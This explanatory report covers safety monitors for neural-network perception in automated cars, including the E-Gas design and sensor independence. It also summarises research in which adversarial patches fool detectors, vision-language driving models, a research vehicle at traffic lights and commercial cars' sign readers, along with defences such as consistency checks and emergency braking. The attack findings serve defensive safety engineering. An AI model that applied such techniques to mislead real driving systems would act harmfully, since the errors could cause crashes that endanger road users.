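One popular way to estimate uncertainty is to run the same image through the network several times, with different parts randomly switched off. Distance estimates of 29, 30 and 31 metres would suggest that the output is stable, while 20, 45 and 70 would suggest that it is unreliable. The repeated runs take computing time that a moving car may not have. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are too slow for real-time use, and that the faster approximations are either still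 too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

Another kind of monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. An autoencoder, for example, is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images like those in its training data well, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the image is unusual. But an unusual image is not necessarily dangerous, because the perception network may still measure an odd-looking truck correctly. The network may also misjudge an ordinary-looking truck, an error the detector could miss.

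Monitors can also look inside the perception network, for example by recording which of its units switch on during training and raising an alarm when a new image produces a different pattern. The survey finds no agreed way to choose which layers to monitor, and results vary across datasets.

The simplest method is to read the confidence score that accompanies the network's answer. But a wrong answer can have a high score, and most methods for correcting the score are designed for networks that sort images into classes, while the example car's network outputs a distance.

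The evidence for all these methods is weak. Ferreira and colleagues mention an earlier comparison in which several of them performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in the papers that introduced them. They also expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors, because attackers aim to make the network fail with high confidence.

#### The scene

A scene monitor uses another source of information about the road, such as a radar that measures a distance of 30 metres when the network reports 45. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) matches typical faults to suitable monitors, such as watchdogs for crashed software. For a missed, false or misplaced object, it lists different kinds of sensor, comparison with a separate safety channel, and a check that the car is in conditions its perception can handle.

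When the two sensors disagree, the car cannot tell from that alone which one is wrong, so it needs a rule for how to respond. If it always acts on the shorter distance, one correct sensor is enough to make it brake for the truck, but one faulty sensor can also make it brake on a clear road. Requiring both sensors to agree before braking prevents that false braking, but it also lets one faulty sensor keep the car from braking for the truck.

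### E-Gas, a monitor for the accelerator pedal

E-Gas, the best-known automotive monitoring design, predates learned perception. It is a three-level concept for engines connected to the accelerator pedal by electronics instead of a cable. A working group of German carmakers standardised it, mainly to prevent unintended acceleration.

Doerr, Niemann and colleagues (2009), in *Method for Controlling a Vehicle Drive Unit*, a patent application, explain the levels:

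- **Level 1** controls the engine. It reads the pedal and sets the torque, the turning force the engine should produce.
- **Level 2** monitors that function. It calculates the highest allowable torque from its own interpretation of the pedal signal, estimates the actual torque from measurements such as air intake, and compares the two.
- **Level 3** checks the computer on which the other levels run.

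Suppose the driver presses the pedal lightly and the allowable torque is 80 newton-metres. A software fault at Level 1 makes the engine produce 150. Level 2 calculates roughly 150 from the air intake, finds that this exceeds 80, and limits the engine speed or cuts the fuel. (The numbers are invented.)

Level 2 would be of little use if it relied on Level 1's data, so AUTOSAR lets E-Gas monitoring software read the raw sensor inputs directly. Doerr and colleagues add that Level 2 stores every variable twice, tests its memory and checks that its program runs in the right order. *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer's blog article, describes a separate Level 3 circuit that sends the main processor test questions and can trigger a reaction itself if the answers are wrong. dSPACE, which makes computers for developing car electronics, notes that Level 3 is less specific to the application than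 Level 2, which developers have to write for the particular function.

Level 2 can stay simple because the pedal is a direct reference for what the engine should do, and reading it again takes a sensor and a few lines of code. Perception has no such reference, because no signal in the car gives the true distance to a truck.

Cruise control shows this limit. Doerr and colleagues count torque requested by adaptive cruise control towards the allowable torque, because cruise control could not work otherwise. Suppose the network reports a gap of 45 metres when the true gap is 30, and cruise control requests 120 newton-metres to close it. Level 2 accepts the request as allowable, the engine delivers the torque, and the comparison detects no fault. According to *EGAS Architecture Concept*, the guidelines make the sender responsible for the content of its messages, while the engine computer checks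 that they arrive intact and up to date. This division is sensible, but it leaves cruise control responsible for a request based on the distance the network reported.

IAV's *Autonomous vehicles can rely on these chassis functions* describes how the engineering company adapted the concept to functions such as steering in automated vehicles. Levels 1 and 2 run on the same control unit but work independently, and Level 3 extends across this unit and a separate monitoring unit. The arrangement can detect errors in the steering computer's calculations, but a correct calculation from a wrong lane path contains no such error.

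### A complex controller and a simple checker

The "doer/checker" pattern generalises the idea behind E-Gas. A complex controller drives the car, and a much simpler checker decides whether each action is acceptable. If an action is unacceptable, a simple backup brings the car to a safe state. The pattern suits the D(D) and QM(D) split described earlier, because only the checker and the backup have to meet the high ASIL.

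The checker could most easily get its information from the controller's own perception, but it would then accept the network's errors, as the lane-path checker described earlier does. Fu and colleagues note the same limitation in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving decisions that assumes perception detects all road users perfectly.

Their own design gives the safety controller dedicated sensors, a second communication network and simpler driving software. The last fallback uses no sensors and only stops the vehicle. The basic doer/checker pattern depends on an ideal monitor, so they also spread monitoring over several layers to let the car keep operating safely if one monitor fails.

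Fu and colleagues used formal verification, a form of mathematical proof, to show that a model of the fault-handling logic meets five safety requirements. This is strong evidence about how the modelled system switches modes once it has detected a fault, but only tests of the safety sensors can show whether they would detect the truck.

### What a monitor may share with the perception

Few monitors are completely separate from the perception they check. Each shared part leaves at least one common cause that could defeat both:

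| Shared part | Common cause left open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The network's output | Any error in that output | The monitor calculates the time to a collision from the reported 45 metres |
| The network's internal features | An image that distorts the early layers, or retraining that changes them | The monitor estimates the distance again from features that already misrepresent the truck |
| The camera | Dirt, glare, misalignment or a misleading pattern | Two different networks misjudge the same image |
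| Training data | Missing situations or wrong labels | Neither network has learned from images of overturned trucks |
| The computer | A processor fault, overload or reset | The network and the monitor stop together |
| The power supply | An outage or unstable voltage | Both switch off |
| The path to the brakes | A broken connection or faulty brake controller | The monitor detects the truck, but the brakes never receive its command |

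A separate computer and power supply protect the monitor against breakdowns, but not against errors in the network's output. Two copies of the same network on two chips would make the same mistake about the truck. Fu and colleagues describe an earlier four-channel design in which the channels had separate processing and control but shared all other subsystems. Counting channels can therefore overstate how much redundancy a car has.

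A second camera of the same type helps if dirt covers the first lens, but much less if the problem is a pattern on the truck, because both cameras can see it. IAV recommends that a backup sensor use a different technology from the main one, to reduce the chance that the same malfunction recurs.

Shared training data is harder to assess. Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same data may still learn different features. The networks might then make different mistakes, but a carmaker cannot count on that, and neither network will have been trained on anything missing from the data.

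A monitor that reads the network's internal values has information about how that network interpreted the image, which Ferreira and colleagues consider valuable for predicting errors. A fully separate image monitor can be more independent, but it lacks this information. A carmaker could use both kinds, with the internal monitor catching some errors early and the safety requirement assigned to a separate sensor.

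The controller and monitor have to share some parts because both act on the same wheels. Any part they share has to meet the original ASIL by itself. A monitor's path to the brakes or fuel supply also needs regular tests, since it may go unused for years and a break in it would cause no symptoms. The E-Gas guidelines call for testing the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, the period between starting and stopping the engine.

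### The chance that both fail

A carmaker might want to multiply the failure rates of the perception and the monitor to estimate how often both fail. The correct formula is:

P(both fail) = P(perception fails) × P(monitor fails, given that perception has failed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the perception fails in 1 in 1,000 situations and the monitor misjudges 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 in 100,000 situations. If the monitor instead misses 80% of the cases that the perception gets wrong, both fail in 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 of situations, or 1 in 1,250, which is 80 times as often.

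The table shows what would happen in a million situations:

| | Independent failures | Monitor misses 80% of the perception's failures |
|---|---|---|
| Perception fails | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Monitor fails | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Both fail | 10 | 800 |

Testing the components separately would give each one the same failure rate in both columns, so it could not reveal the difference. Engineers have to test the monitor on situations where the perception fails. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 of these, they would need about 300 perception failures without a miss. If the perception fails once per 1,000 situations, collecting that many failures would take about 300,000 situations.

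A safety monitor and the perception system it checks can fail at the same time even when they share no parts. Heavy spray can degrade both a camera and a laser scanner.

### When further training makes the monitor less useful

The monitor's miss rate can also change even if the monitor stays the same. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, for *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). Their controller was a single neural network that learned to drive by trial and error. They saved five versions at successive stages of training and tested each in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic conditions and four random variations.

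The monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It located obstacles with a simulated laser scanner, estimated their relative speed from two successive measurements, and braked if the car was about to come too close.

The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the same trip with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. This let them measure the monitor's coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented.

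The table compares the second and fifth versions of the controller:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
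| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, version 5 was safer than version 2 when driving without the monitor but less safe when driving with it. In the default traffic, for example, version 2 would cause 500 crashes over 1,000 km, of which the monitor would prevent 380 and leave 120. Version 5 would cause 290, of which the monitor would prevent about 165 and leave 125. The extra training had mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

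If engineers had measured the monitor's coverage with version 2 and assumed it was the same for version 5, they would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per km for version 5. The simulation gave 0.174, so their prediction would have been 39% too low.

The effect was not universal. With the monitor, version 5 still crashed less often than versions 1, 3 and 4 in every traffic condition. All the controllers were also far worse than any real product, crashing once every one to three and a half kilometres when they drove alone. Terrosi and colleagues say the result proves that the effect can occur, but does not show how common the effect is in real cars.

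The study still suggests that separate parts are not enough to make a monitor independent. The monitor had its own sensor and conventional software, but its usefulness depended on which mistakes the controller made. A carmaker that retrains its network therefore has to test the network and monitor together again, which is much more work than testing the network alone.

### Detecting the error is not enough

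To prevent an accident, a monitor must do more than detect an error. It must cover the right hazard, act in time and with enough authority, and raise few false alarms. The car must also have a safe action to take when the monitor intervenes.

Each hazard from the earlier analysis needs a monitor that can detect it. The laser-based monitor in the simulation brakes for obstacles, but it would not brake for a car that follows a wrong lane path towards a ditch, because a ditch is not an object in front of the car.

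At 50 km/h, the top speed in the simulation, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop. A stationary obstacle two seconds away is nearly 28 metres ahead, which leaves about 1.1 seconds to detect it and start braking. Waiting for confirmation uses up some of this time. The E-Gas guidelines distinguish an "assumed" defect from a "confirmed" one and call for a suitable reaction to each, so a car could start braking gently while the monitor takes another measurement.

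**Authority.** A monitor that can only sound a warning depends on the driver to brake, and one that can only cut engine power would barely slow the car before it reached the truck. Preventing that crash takes full braking. But a monitor that can brake fully can also do so by mistake, which is a new hazard with its own ASIL.

In the simulation, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of the time steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps per second, evenly spread alarms would occur every 10 to 25 seconds. Some may have been early warnings of a real crash, because the researchers counted any alarm more than two seconds before a crash as false.

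The replayed car did not brake for these alerts, so the replay could not show crashes that such braking might cause on a real road, such as a rear-end collision. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the alerts, but probably also its coverage. A version that people would tolerate in their cars is therefore likely to have lower coverage than the measured 54% to 76%.

A monitor needs a safe action to take when it rejects the car's perception. For E-Gas, reducing engine power is safe in most situations because the car simply slows down. Stopping is harder to do safely when a car has rejected its own perception, because another vehicle may hit it if it stops in its lane on a motorway. Fu and colleagues cite an estimate that finding a safe place to stop could take several minutes, and the car still has to know where the road goes during that time. An attentive driver can take over within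 seconds, but without one, the car needs a second source of perception good enough to drive with, even if only slowly.

### Does a good monitor need learned perception itself?

There is a serious argument that a simple scene monitor cannot work. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate it with an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but slow only slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser measurement does not distinguish the two, and stopping for every object would make the car impractical. Camera pixels contain the necessary information, but extracting it takes a neural network. A monitor that can judge the scene would therefore share the weaknesses of the perception it checks, and might need its own monitor.

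One reply is that the monitor can have an easier task. The perception system has to identify what is ahead and predict what it will do, while the monitor may only have to determine whether something solid is in the way and whether the car can still stop. The simulated monitor could not recognise a pedestrian, yet it prevented more than half of the crashes in every test condition. It also raised many alerts because its check was so simple.

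The monitor can also concentrate on the moments when an error would be dangerous. Ferreira and colleagues describe research by Dreossi and others, who found that an obstacle detector's errors threatened safety only at certain combinations of speed and distance. A monitor could ignore an unidentified object 150 metres away and intervene only just before the car can no longer stop in time, when it matters much less whether the object is a pedestrian or a truck.

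Others may accept a learned monitor but give it a different sensor and different training data. The safety argument then depends on how rarely both networks fail together, so neither has to be perfect and there is no need for an endless chain of monitors. However, a learned monitor is as hard to develop to a high ASIL as any other network, so this approach loses much of the simplicity that made monitors attractive.

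The argument is fairly weak for the distance to a truck, because radar and laser scanners measure distance directly. It is much stronger for the lane path, because lane markings are flat paint, often worn or covered, and deciding which lines belong to the current lane takes interpretation. The example car could plausibly have a simple, independent monitor for distance. For the lane path, its maker would probably have to choose between a learned monitor, a detailed map with precise positioning, and a weaker safety requirement that relies on the driver to notice when the car drifts.

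## What have adversarial patches been shown to do to driving systems?

Researchers have tested adversarial patches on networks alone, in simulators, on a research vehicle and on commercial cars. A patch that reliably misleads a network often has no effect on a complete car, because the car rarely acts on a single image. But some patches have succeeded in each of these settings, including one that made a research vehicle drive through a red light and one that made a commercial car stop displaying a STOP sign.

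### Networks on their own

The simplest test is to give a network images that contain a patch and count its wrong answers. *AdvScene* (2026) describes two public collections of such images. APRICOT contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real surroundings, and REAP contains real driving images with patches added digitally.

A patch can also affect parts of the image it does not cover. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested segmentation networks, which label every pixel with a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The networks mislabeled pixels outside the patch, so a patch on one object may change how a network labels another.

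Tests like these are cheap, repeatable and good for comparing networks. They are much less informative about accidents because they count images, and a car's camera takes about 30 every second. A network that misses a pedestrian in half of all images scores 50% no matter which images it misses. If it misses every second image, other software can easily fill the gaps, but if it misses every image in the last half of the approach, the car may hit the pedestrian.

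### Simulated driving

*AD²* (2026) distinguishes between open-loop and closed-loop tests of a whole driving system. In an open-loop test, the system receives recorded sensor data, which its decisions can't affect. In a closed-loop test, its decisions move a simulated car and so determine what the camera records next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car recovers from an early mistake.

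Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) report in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* that work from 2021 showed patches could make an automated lane-centring system leave its lane within the driver's reaction time. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested well-known attacks on object detection in closed loop. None caused a collision or a traffic violation, although some had made the detector miss its target more than 70% of the time. Attacks designed with the whole system in mind did much better, so the failure of the older ones does not show that complete systems are safe.

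Newer systems may be more exposed. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three vision-language models, networks that take in camera images and produce text, in this case a description of the scene and a recommended action. In one scenario in the CARLA simulator, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, it drove beside a concrete barrier at 85 km/h. The table shows how often each model recommended the unsafe action in the two scenarios combined, and how often it mentioned the pedestrian.

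| Model | Unsafe action, no patch | Unsafe action, with patch | Pedestrian mentioned, no patch | Pedestrian mentioned, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8% | 76.0% | 92.3% | 21.2% |
| OmniDrive | 5.1% | 73.5% | 89.7% | 34.8% |
| LeapVAD | 6.3% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.2% |

At the crossing, LeapVAD recommended the unsafe action, driving on, in 68.4% of images and mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of images the model mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended driving on. A monitor that checked only whether the model mentioned the pedestrian would have accepted those images.

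The models also repeated the unsafe recommendation, on average in six to eight consecutive images taken half a second apart, or for about three to four seconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 25 metres in three seconds.

Fernandez and colleagues counted recommendations rather than crashes and describe no monitor or emergency brake that might have intervened. All three models were research systems that used only a camera. The results are therefore strong evidence about these models' recommendations, but they do not show how often a car built around one of them would crash.

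### Why a misread image need not change the manoeuvre

Most driving systems track objects over time. A tracker predicts where each known object should appear in the next image, matches new detections to these predictions, and drops an object only after it has gone undetected for a set number of images. If that number is 30 and the camera takes 30 images per second, the system keeps tracking a pedestrian for one second after last detecting them.

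Tracking is a poor defence against errors that persist across images, though it works well against intermittent ones. A patch's errors tend to occur in consecutive images, as they did in the vision-language models, because those images are very similar. If a patch hid a pedestrian in 70% of images and the errors were independent, the chance of it hiding the pedestrian in 30 consecutive images would be 0.7³⁰, or about 1 in 44,000. The similarity between images makes the actual chance higher.

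A map helps with objects that don't move, such as traffic lights, but it can't provide the distance to a truck. If the map includes the locations of traffic lights, the car can reject a light detected anywhere else and detect when an expected light is missing.

Several cameras can help too. They may all see the same patch, but a different angle or focal length can change its effect.

### A research vehicle at traffic lights

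*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) tested all three safeguards on an automated Audi Q5 belonging to research institutes in Karlsruhe, at a closed test site with real traffic lights. Two camera streams each fed a separate detection network. Software then combined the detections over time and compared them with a map to determine whether the car should stop.

This software removed many of the errors that patches had caused in the networks alone. It discarded false traffic lights because they did not match the map. When a real light disappeared, it reported the state as unknown instead of assuming green. At junctions with several lights for the same lane, misreading one had no effect because the correct reading of another overrode it.

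Junctions with a single light were more vulnerable. The patch only slightly reduced the software's confidence under a bright, clear sky, but under an overcast sky the software sometimes read red as green, and the car drove on without slowing. As the car came closer, the software sometimes recovered the correct colour and then lost it again, so the car alternated between keeping its speed and braking fully. By the time the software settled on red, the car could no longer stop at the line and came to rest inside the junction.

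The paper describes these errors as "inconsistent" in one place and "reliably achieved" at medium distances in another, and it doesn't report the number of runs. It is good evidence that a patch can cause a real automated car to run a red light, but it can't be used to estimate how often this would happen.

The paper describes no separate safety monitor. Designing one would be difficult because radar and laser scanners, which can confirm the distance to a truck, can't read the colour of a traffic light. An independent source for the colour would have to be something like a radio message from the light. Without one, the second camera and the map make errors less frequent, but the car still depends on camera images for the colour.

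### Commercial cars and traffic signs

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could mislead a commercial car's sign reader. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked how far such results apply to other cars. Without access to the cars' software, they tested four cars from leading brands on the US market, all 2023 or 2024 models, with patches based on three earlier studies. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display a STOP sign or a 25 mph speed limit when the driver needed it.

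Only 2 of the 30 combinations (6.7%) of car, sign and patch succeeded. The original studies had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against research networks that the patches had not been designed for. Both successful patches hid the STOP sign from the same car in all three runs, though that car read the speed limit correctly every time.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory may explain much of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as if it were there. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work whenever the car might otherwise detect and store the sign.

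This memory protects against missed signs but makes false ones more likely. Suppose the car has five independent chances to read a sign, and a patch has a 50% probability of misleading it each time. The patch hides a real sign only if it works all five times, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%. It creates a false sign if it works even once, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs.

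However, memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the STOP sign had this memory and the one car without it read the sign correctly in every test. With only four cars, differences between their networks could matter just as much.

The small number of runs also leaves the success rates uncertain. A patch that failed in three out of three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave each car over 20 seconds to read a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 mph, it would have had less than 4 seconds. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

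In every case, the tests observed only the symbols on the car's display. A STOP sign missing from the display could mislead a driver who relies on it, but the tests did not examine whether any of these cars would steer or brake wrongly.

### Which separation does each effect threaten?

Some of these experiments show how a single image or object could defeat a separation that a safety case relies on. The table covers four such effects. Most of the experiments were not designed with ISO 26262 in mind, so they do not directly test freedom from interference or independence. None of the studies in the table describes a separate safety monitor.

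| Effect | What it threatens | Where researchers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| One image misleads several functions | Independence of functions that use the same camera | Networks only |
| One object misleads a camera and a laser scanner | Independence of the two sensors | Simulation |
| An image lengthens processing time | Timing separation | Embedded computer with recorded driving data |
| One image misleads a planner and its learned checker | Independence of planner and checker | Recorded driving data |

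#### One image, several functions

The example car's network has shared early layers and separate outputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021) tested a similarly structured network from the car supplier Valeo that estimated distance, labelled the road scene, detected objects and identified movement. They altered 100 images to disturb one output at a time and measured the effect on the others.

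In one test, an attack meant to make near objects seem far away also reduced the accuracy of scene labels by 40% and of object detection by 39%. Movement detection lost only 4%, mainly because it compares two images and the researchers had altered only one. In the example car, the equivalent would be an image that makes the truck seem farther away and also distorts the lane path.

Separate networks reduce this problem but do not remove it. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested six object detectors and five segmentation networks on 1,000 driving images. The table shows what happened when they altered the images to mislead one detector. The score measures accuracy from 0 to 100, and the backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image.

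| Network | Score, original images | Score, altered images |
|---|---|---|
| The targeted detector | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| A segmentation network with the same type of backbone | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| A segmentation network with a very different backbone | 21.0 | 9.4 |

The different backbone helped considerably, but that network still lost more than half its accuracy. A carmaker using a second camera network as a monitor should therefore choose a very different design, but it still cannot treat the two networks' errors as independent.

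Both studies altered the whole image digitally instead of using a patch. They are good evidence that one altered image can cause errors in several outputs, but not that a printed pattern has done so in a moving car's system.

#### One object, two kinds of sensor

A printed pattern has little effect on a laser scanner, which measures distance by timing reflected light, and this is a strong reason to combine one with a camera. But both sensors observe the same object, and its shape can matter as well as its appearance. Cao, Wang and others reported in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that one physical object could mislead a system that combined both sensors, and they used simulation to examine the effect on driving.

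The laser scanner in such a system is part of perception. A monitor would need to evaluate the scanner's data separately, before the software merges them with the camera's.

#### Images that take longer to process

Some images make perception slow instead of wrong. A tracker, for example, needs more time when it has more objects to match, so an image that produces many false detections creates extra work. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, says the consequences for the whole system depend on how much spare time it has, whether it limits the extra work, and what it does when a result is late.

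Suppose the example car has 33 milliseconds to process each image, and it normally needs 20 for the network and 3 for the tracker. If the tracker takes three times as long, the total is 29 milliseconds and the car still meets its deadline. If it takes six times as long, the total is 38 and the car misses it. The danger of slowing one component therefore depends on how much time the system has to spare, as well as on the size of the slowdown.

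Published measurements of perception delay vary widely. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) used digitally altered driving recordings on an embedded computer and found mostly modest delays, with severe deadline misses only in a stress test. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average delay of 8.3 seconds. *SlowTrack* (2023) links slower perception to vehicle crashes.

An execution budget for the tracker would protect AEB's own calculation, but AEB would then run without an up-to-date list of objects, and the car could still brake too late.

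A watchdog can detect a late result, but not a wrong distance. Gu and colleagues point out that these images may leave the network's answers unchanged, so a monitor that checks only the answers could miss the delay.

#### A checker that uses the same image

Some newer driving systems generate thousands of possible paths and use learned scores to choose one. The scores may include an estimate of collision risk, but the network calculates this estimate from the same camera features that the rest of the planner uses, so it is not an independent safety check.

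In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) simulated patches in recorded driving images. The share of scenarios with a collision rose from 2.6% to 9.1% in one planner with such scores, and from 0.7% to 2.9% in another. These learned scores may have prevented other collisions, but they were not an independent barrier. A separate filter that compared the chosen path with a laser scanner's measurements would at least have used data that the altered image could not change.

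### Defences inside the perception

One of the best-known ways to make perception harder to mislead is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from deceptive images. Chen and colleagues applied a related method, which also changes the network's structure, to one of their detectors. Its score on altered images rose from 0.18 to 6.2, but its score on ordinary images fell from 30.2 to 19.8. The hardened detector was therefore worse in everyday driving and still missed most objects under attack. They note that further tuning might improve both scores.

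Filtering the image involves a similar compromise. Sobh and colleagues slightly blurred their altered images, and in one test this cut the loss in scene-label accuracy from 87% to 14%. But the same blur reduced object detection by 34% on unaltered images, so a car that used it would detect objects less well on every journey, while attacks may be very rare.

Developers can also harden perception against attacks that slow it down. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used adversarial training to raise an attacked detector's speed from 13 to 43 images per second on an embedded computer. Limiting how many detections the tracker accepts makes processing time more predictable, but the tracker may then drop a real pedestrian along with the false objects.

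#### Comparing two outputs of the same system

Another approach is to look for contradictions between outputs. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (2022) compared the edges of objects in the image with those in the distance and segmentation outputs. Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm compared the objects found by a detector with those found by a segmentation network.

Suppose the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation network reports 8, and 6 objects match in position and type. The matching shares are 6/10 = 0.60 and 6/8 = 0.75. The score is the harmonic mean of these shares, a kind of average that stays closer to the lower value. Here it is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. If the score is below a chosen threshold, the system treats the image as altered.

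In one comparison, ordinary images scored 0.91 on average, and images altered to mislead one of the networks scored 0.10 or less. The researchers then altered images to mislead both networks while keeping their outputs consistent, which raised the score to 0.52. Even then, the check would rank an altered image as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 95% of the time. They also report that the check detected a physical patch on a traffic sign.

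These results are impressive, but they are statistical and apply only to the attacks tested. The threshold also matters, because if the check wrongly rejected 1% of ordinary images, a camera taking 30 images per second would cause 18 false alarms a minute.

The best pairs of networks had similar designs. An image that misled one usually misled the other too, but their wrong answers differed, so the contradiction was easy to detect. In ISO's terms, this was a common cause failure but not a common mode failure. Such a pair can provide a useful alarm, but neither network can take over afterwards, because both have interpreted the scene incorrectly.

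#### What a proof can cover

A few defences come with a mathematical guarantee. Chen and colleagues mention certified methods that restrict how much of the image each internal feature can depend on. A patch can then corrupt only a limited number of features, so it is sometimes possible to prove that no patch within the assumed limits changes the network's answer for a given image.

This is much stronger than a good test result, but the proof applies only to the images for which the method succeeds and to patches that satisfy its assumptions. A proof that a network will always classify a sign correctly also does not guarantee that it will measure the distance to a truck correctly. And if glare had already made the unprotected answer wrong, a guarantee that a patch cannot change it does not help.

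#### Fewer errors, but no second source

All of these defences can reduce the number of errors that the perception component passes on, but none gives the car another source of information about the road.

In the invented example from the discussion of monitors, a dependent monitor missed 800 of 1,000 perception failures. If a defence reduced the failures to 200 and the monitor still missed 80% of them, 160 would go undetected. With the original, undefended network and an independent monitor that misses 1%, only 10 would go undetected.

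A carmaker can count the lower error rate towards the acceptance criterion in ISO 21448, which may be a good reason to use such a defence. But the carmaker cannot use the defence to justify an ASIL decomposition, because it adds no independent element.

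## Do safety monitors prevent crashes when perception is deceived?

Safety monitors prevent some of these crashes. In one set of simulations, automatic emergency braking (AEB) with its own source of distance data prevented every accident that wrong distances would have caused. When it relied on the deceived network for distances, it prevented fewer than one in five. When the lane path was wrong, AEB prevented about 40% of accidents with either source, mostly because it happened to brake for the vehicle ahead.

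These figures come from *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Chen and colleagues at Qualcomm in the previous section. Chen, Xiao and colleagues tested the safeguards separately and together, and also found that adding one can make the outcome worse.

### How the simulation worked

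The researchers ran version 0.9.7 of openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that controls speed and steering, in the MetaDrive driving simulator. The car cruised at 50 mph and approached a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 metres away. In four of the six scenarios, this lead vehicle held its speed, accelerated, slowed down or braked suddenly to a stop. In the fifth, a vehicle cut in from the next lane, and in the sixth, one of two lead vehicles moved out of the way.

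Chen and colleagues changed the network's outputs directly instead of placing patches in the simulated scenes. They based the size of the changes on earlier studies of patches. Distance errors made the lead vehicle seem 10 to 38 metres farther away than it was. Curvature errors changed the intended sharpness of the car's turns by 3%. A third set of runs combined both errors.

Each error type ran ten times in every scenario from both starting distances. That makes 6 × 2 × 10 = 120 runs per error type, or 360 for each combination of safeguards. There were three safeguards:

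- **AEB** divides the distance to the lead vehicle by the closing speed to get the time to collision. At a speed of *v* metres per second, it starts braking at 90% force when this time falls below *v*/3.8 seconds, and brakes fully below *v*/9.8 seconds. The researchers switched it off, gave it the network's altered output, or gave it an independent source that was always correct.
- **Command limits**, copied from openpilot's firmware, block any command to accelerate faster than 2 metres per second squared or brake harder than 3.5.
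- **A simulated driver** brakes hard 2.5 seconds after a collision warning, an unexpected acceleration, a cut-in, or an unsafe speed or gap. The driver also steers back to the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a lane-departure warning, or after the car comes within half a metre of a lane line.

When the safeguards conflicted, AEB had the highest priority and the command limits the lowest. Without safeguards, every run with altered outputs ended in an accident. The car hit the lead vehicle, left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it.

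### Emergency braking on its own

The table shows the share of accidents that AEB prevented without help from the driver or the command limits.

| Error in the network's output | AEB uses the network's output | AEB uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 19.17% | 100% |
| Path curvature | 40.00% | 40.83% |
| Both | 25.83% | 41.67% |

Under the study's braking rule, a distance error can determine whether AEB brakes, so the source of its distance data matters a great deal. Suppose the car is travelling at 16 metres per second, 12 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 13. With the true distance, the time to collision is 12/3 = 4 seconds, which is below the threshold of 16/3.8 = 4.2 seconds, so AEB brakes. The network's error at this range was 38 metres, so with the network's distance AEB would receive 50 metres, calculate almost 17 seconds and not brake.

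In the joint-failure formula from the discussion of monitors, sharing the source raised the chance that AEB missed a perception failure from 0% to about 81%.

For curvature errors, the choice of distance source for AEB changed the result in only one of 120 runs. AEB monitors the gap to the vehicle ahead and does not check whether the car is in its lane, so a better distance measurement cannot reveal a wrong path. The curvature errors also left the network's distance output unchanged, so the source labeled as compromised in the study was still giving AEB the correct distance.

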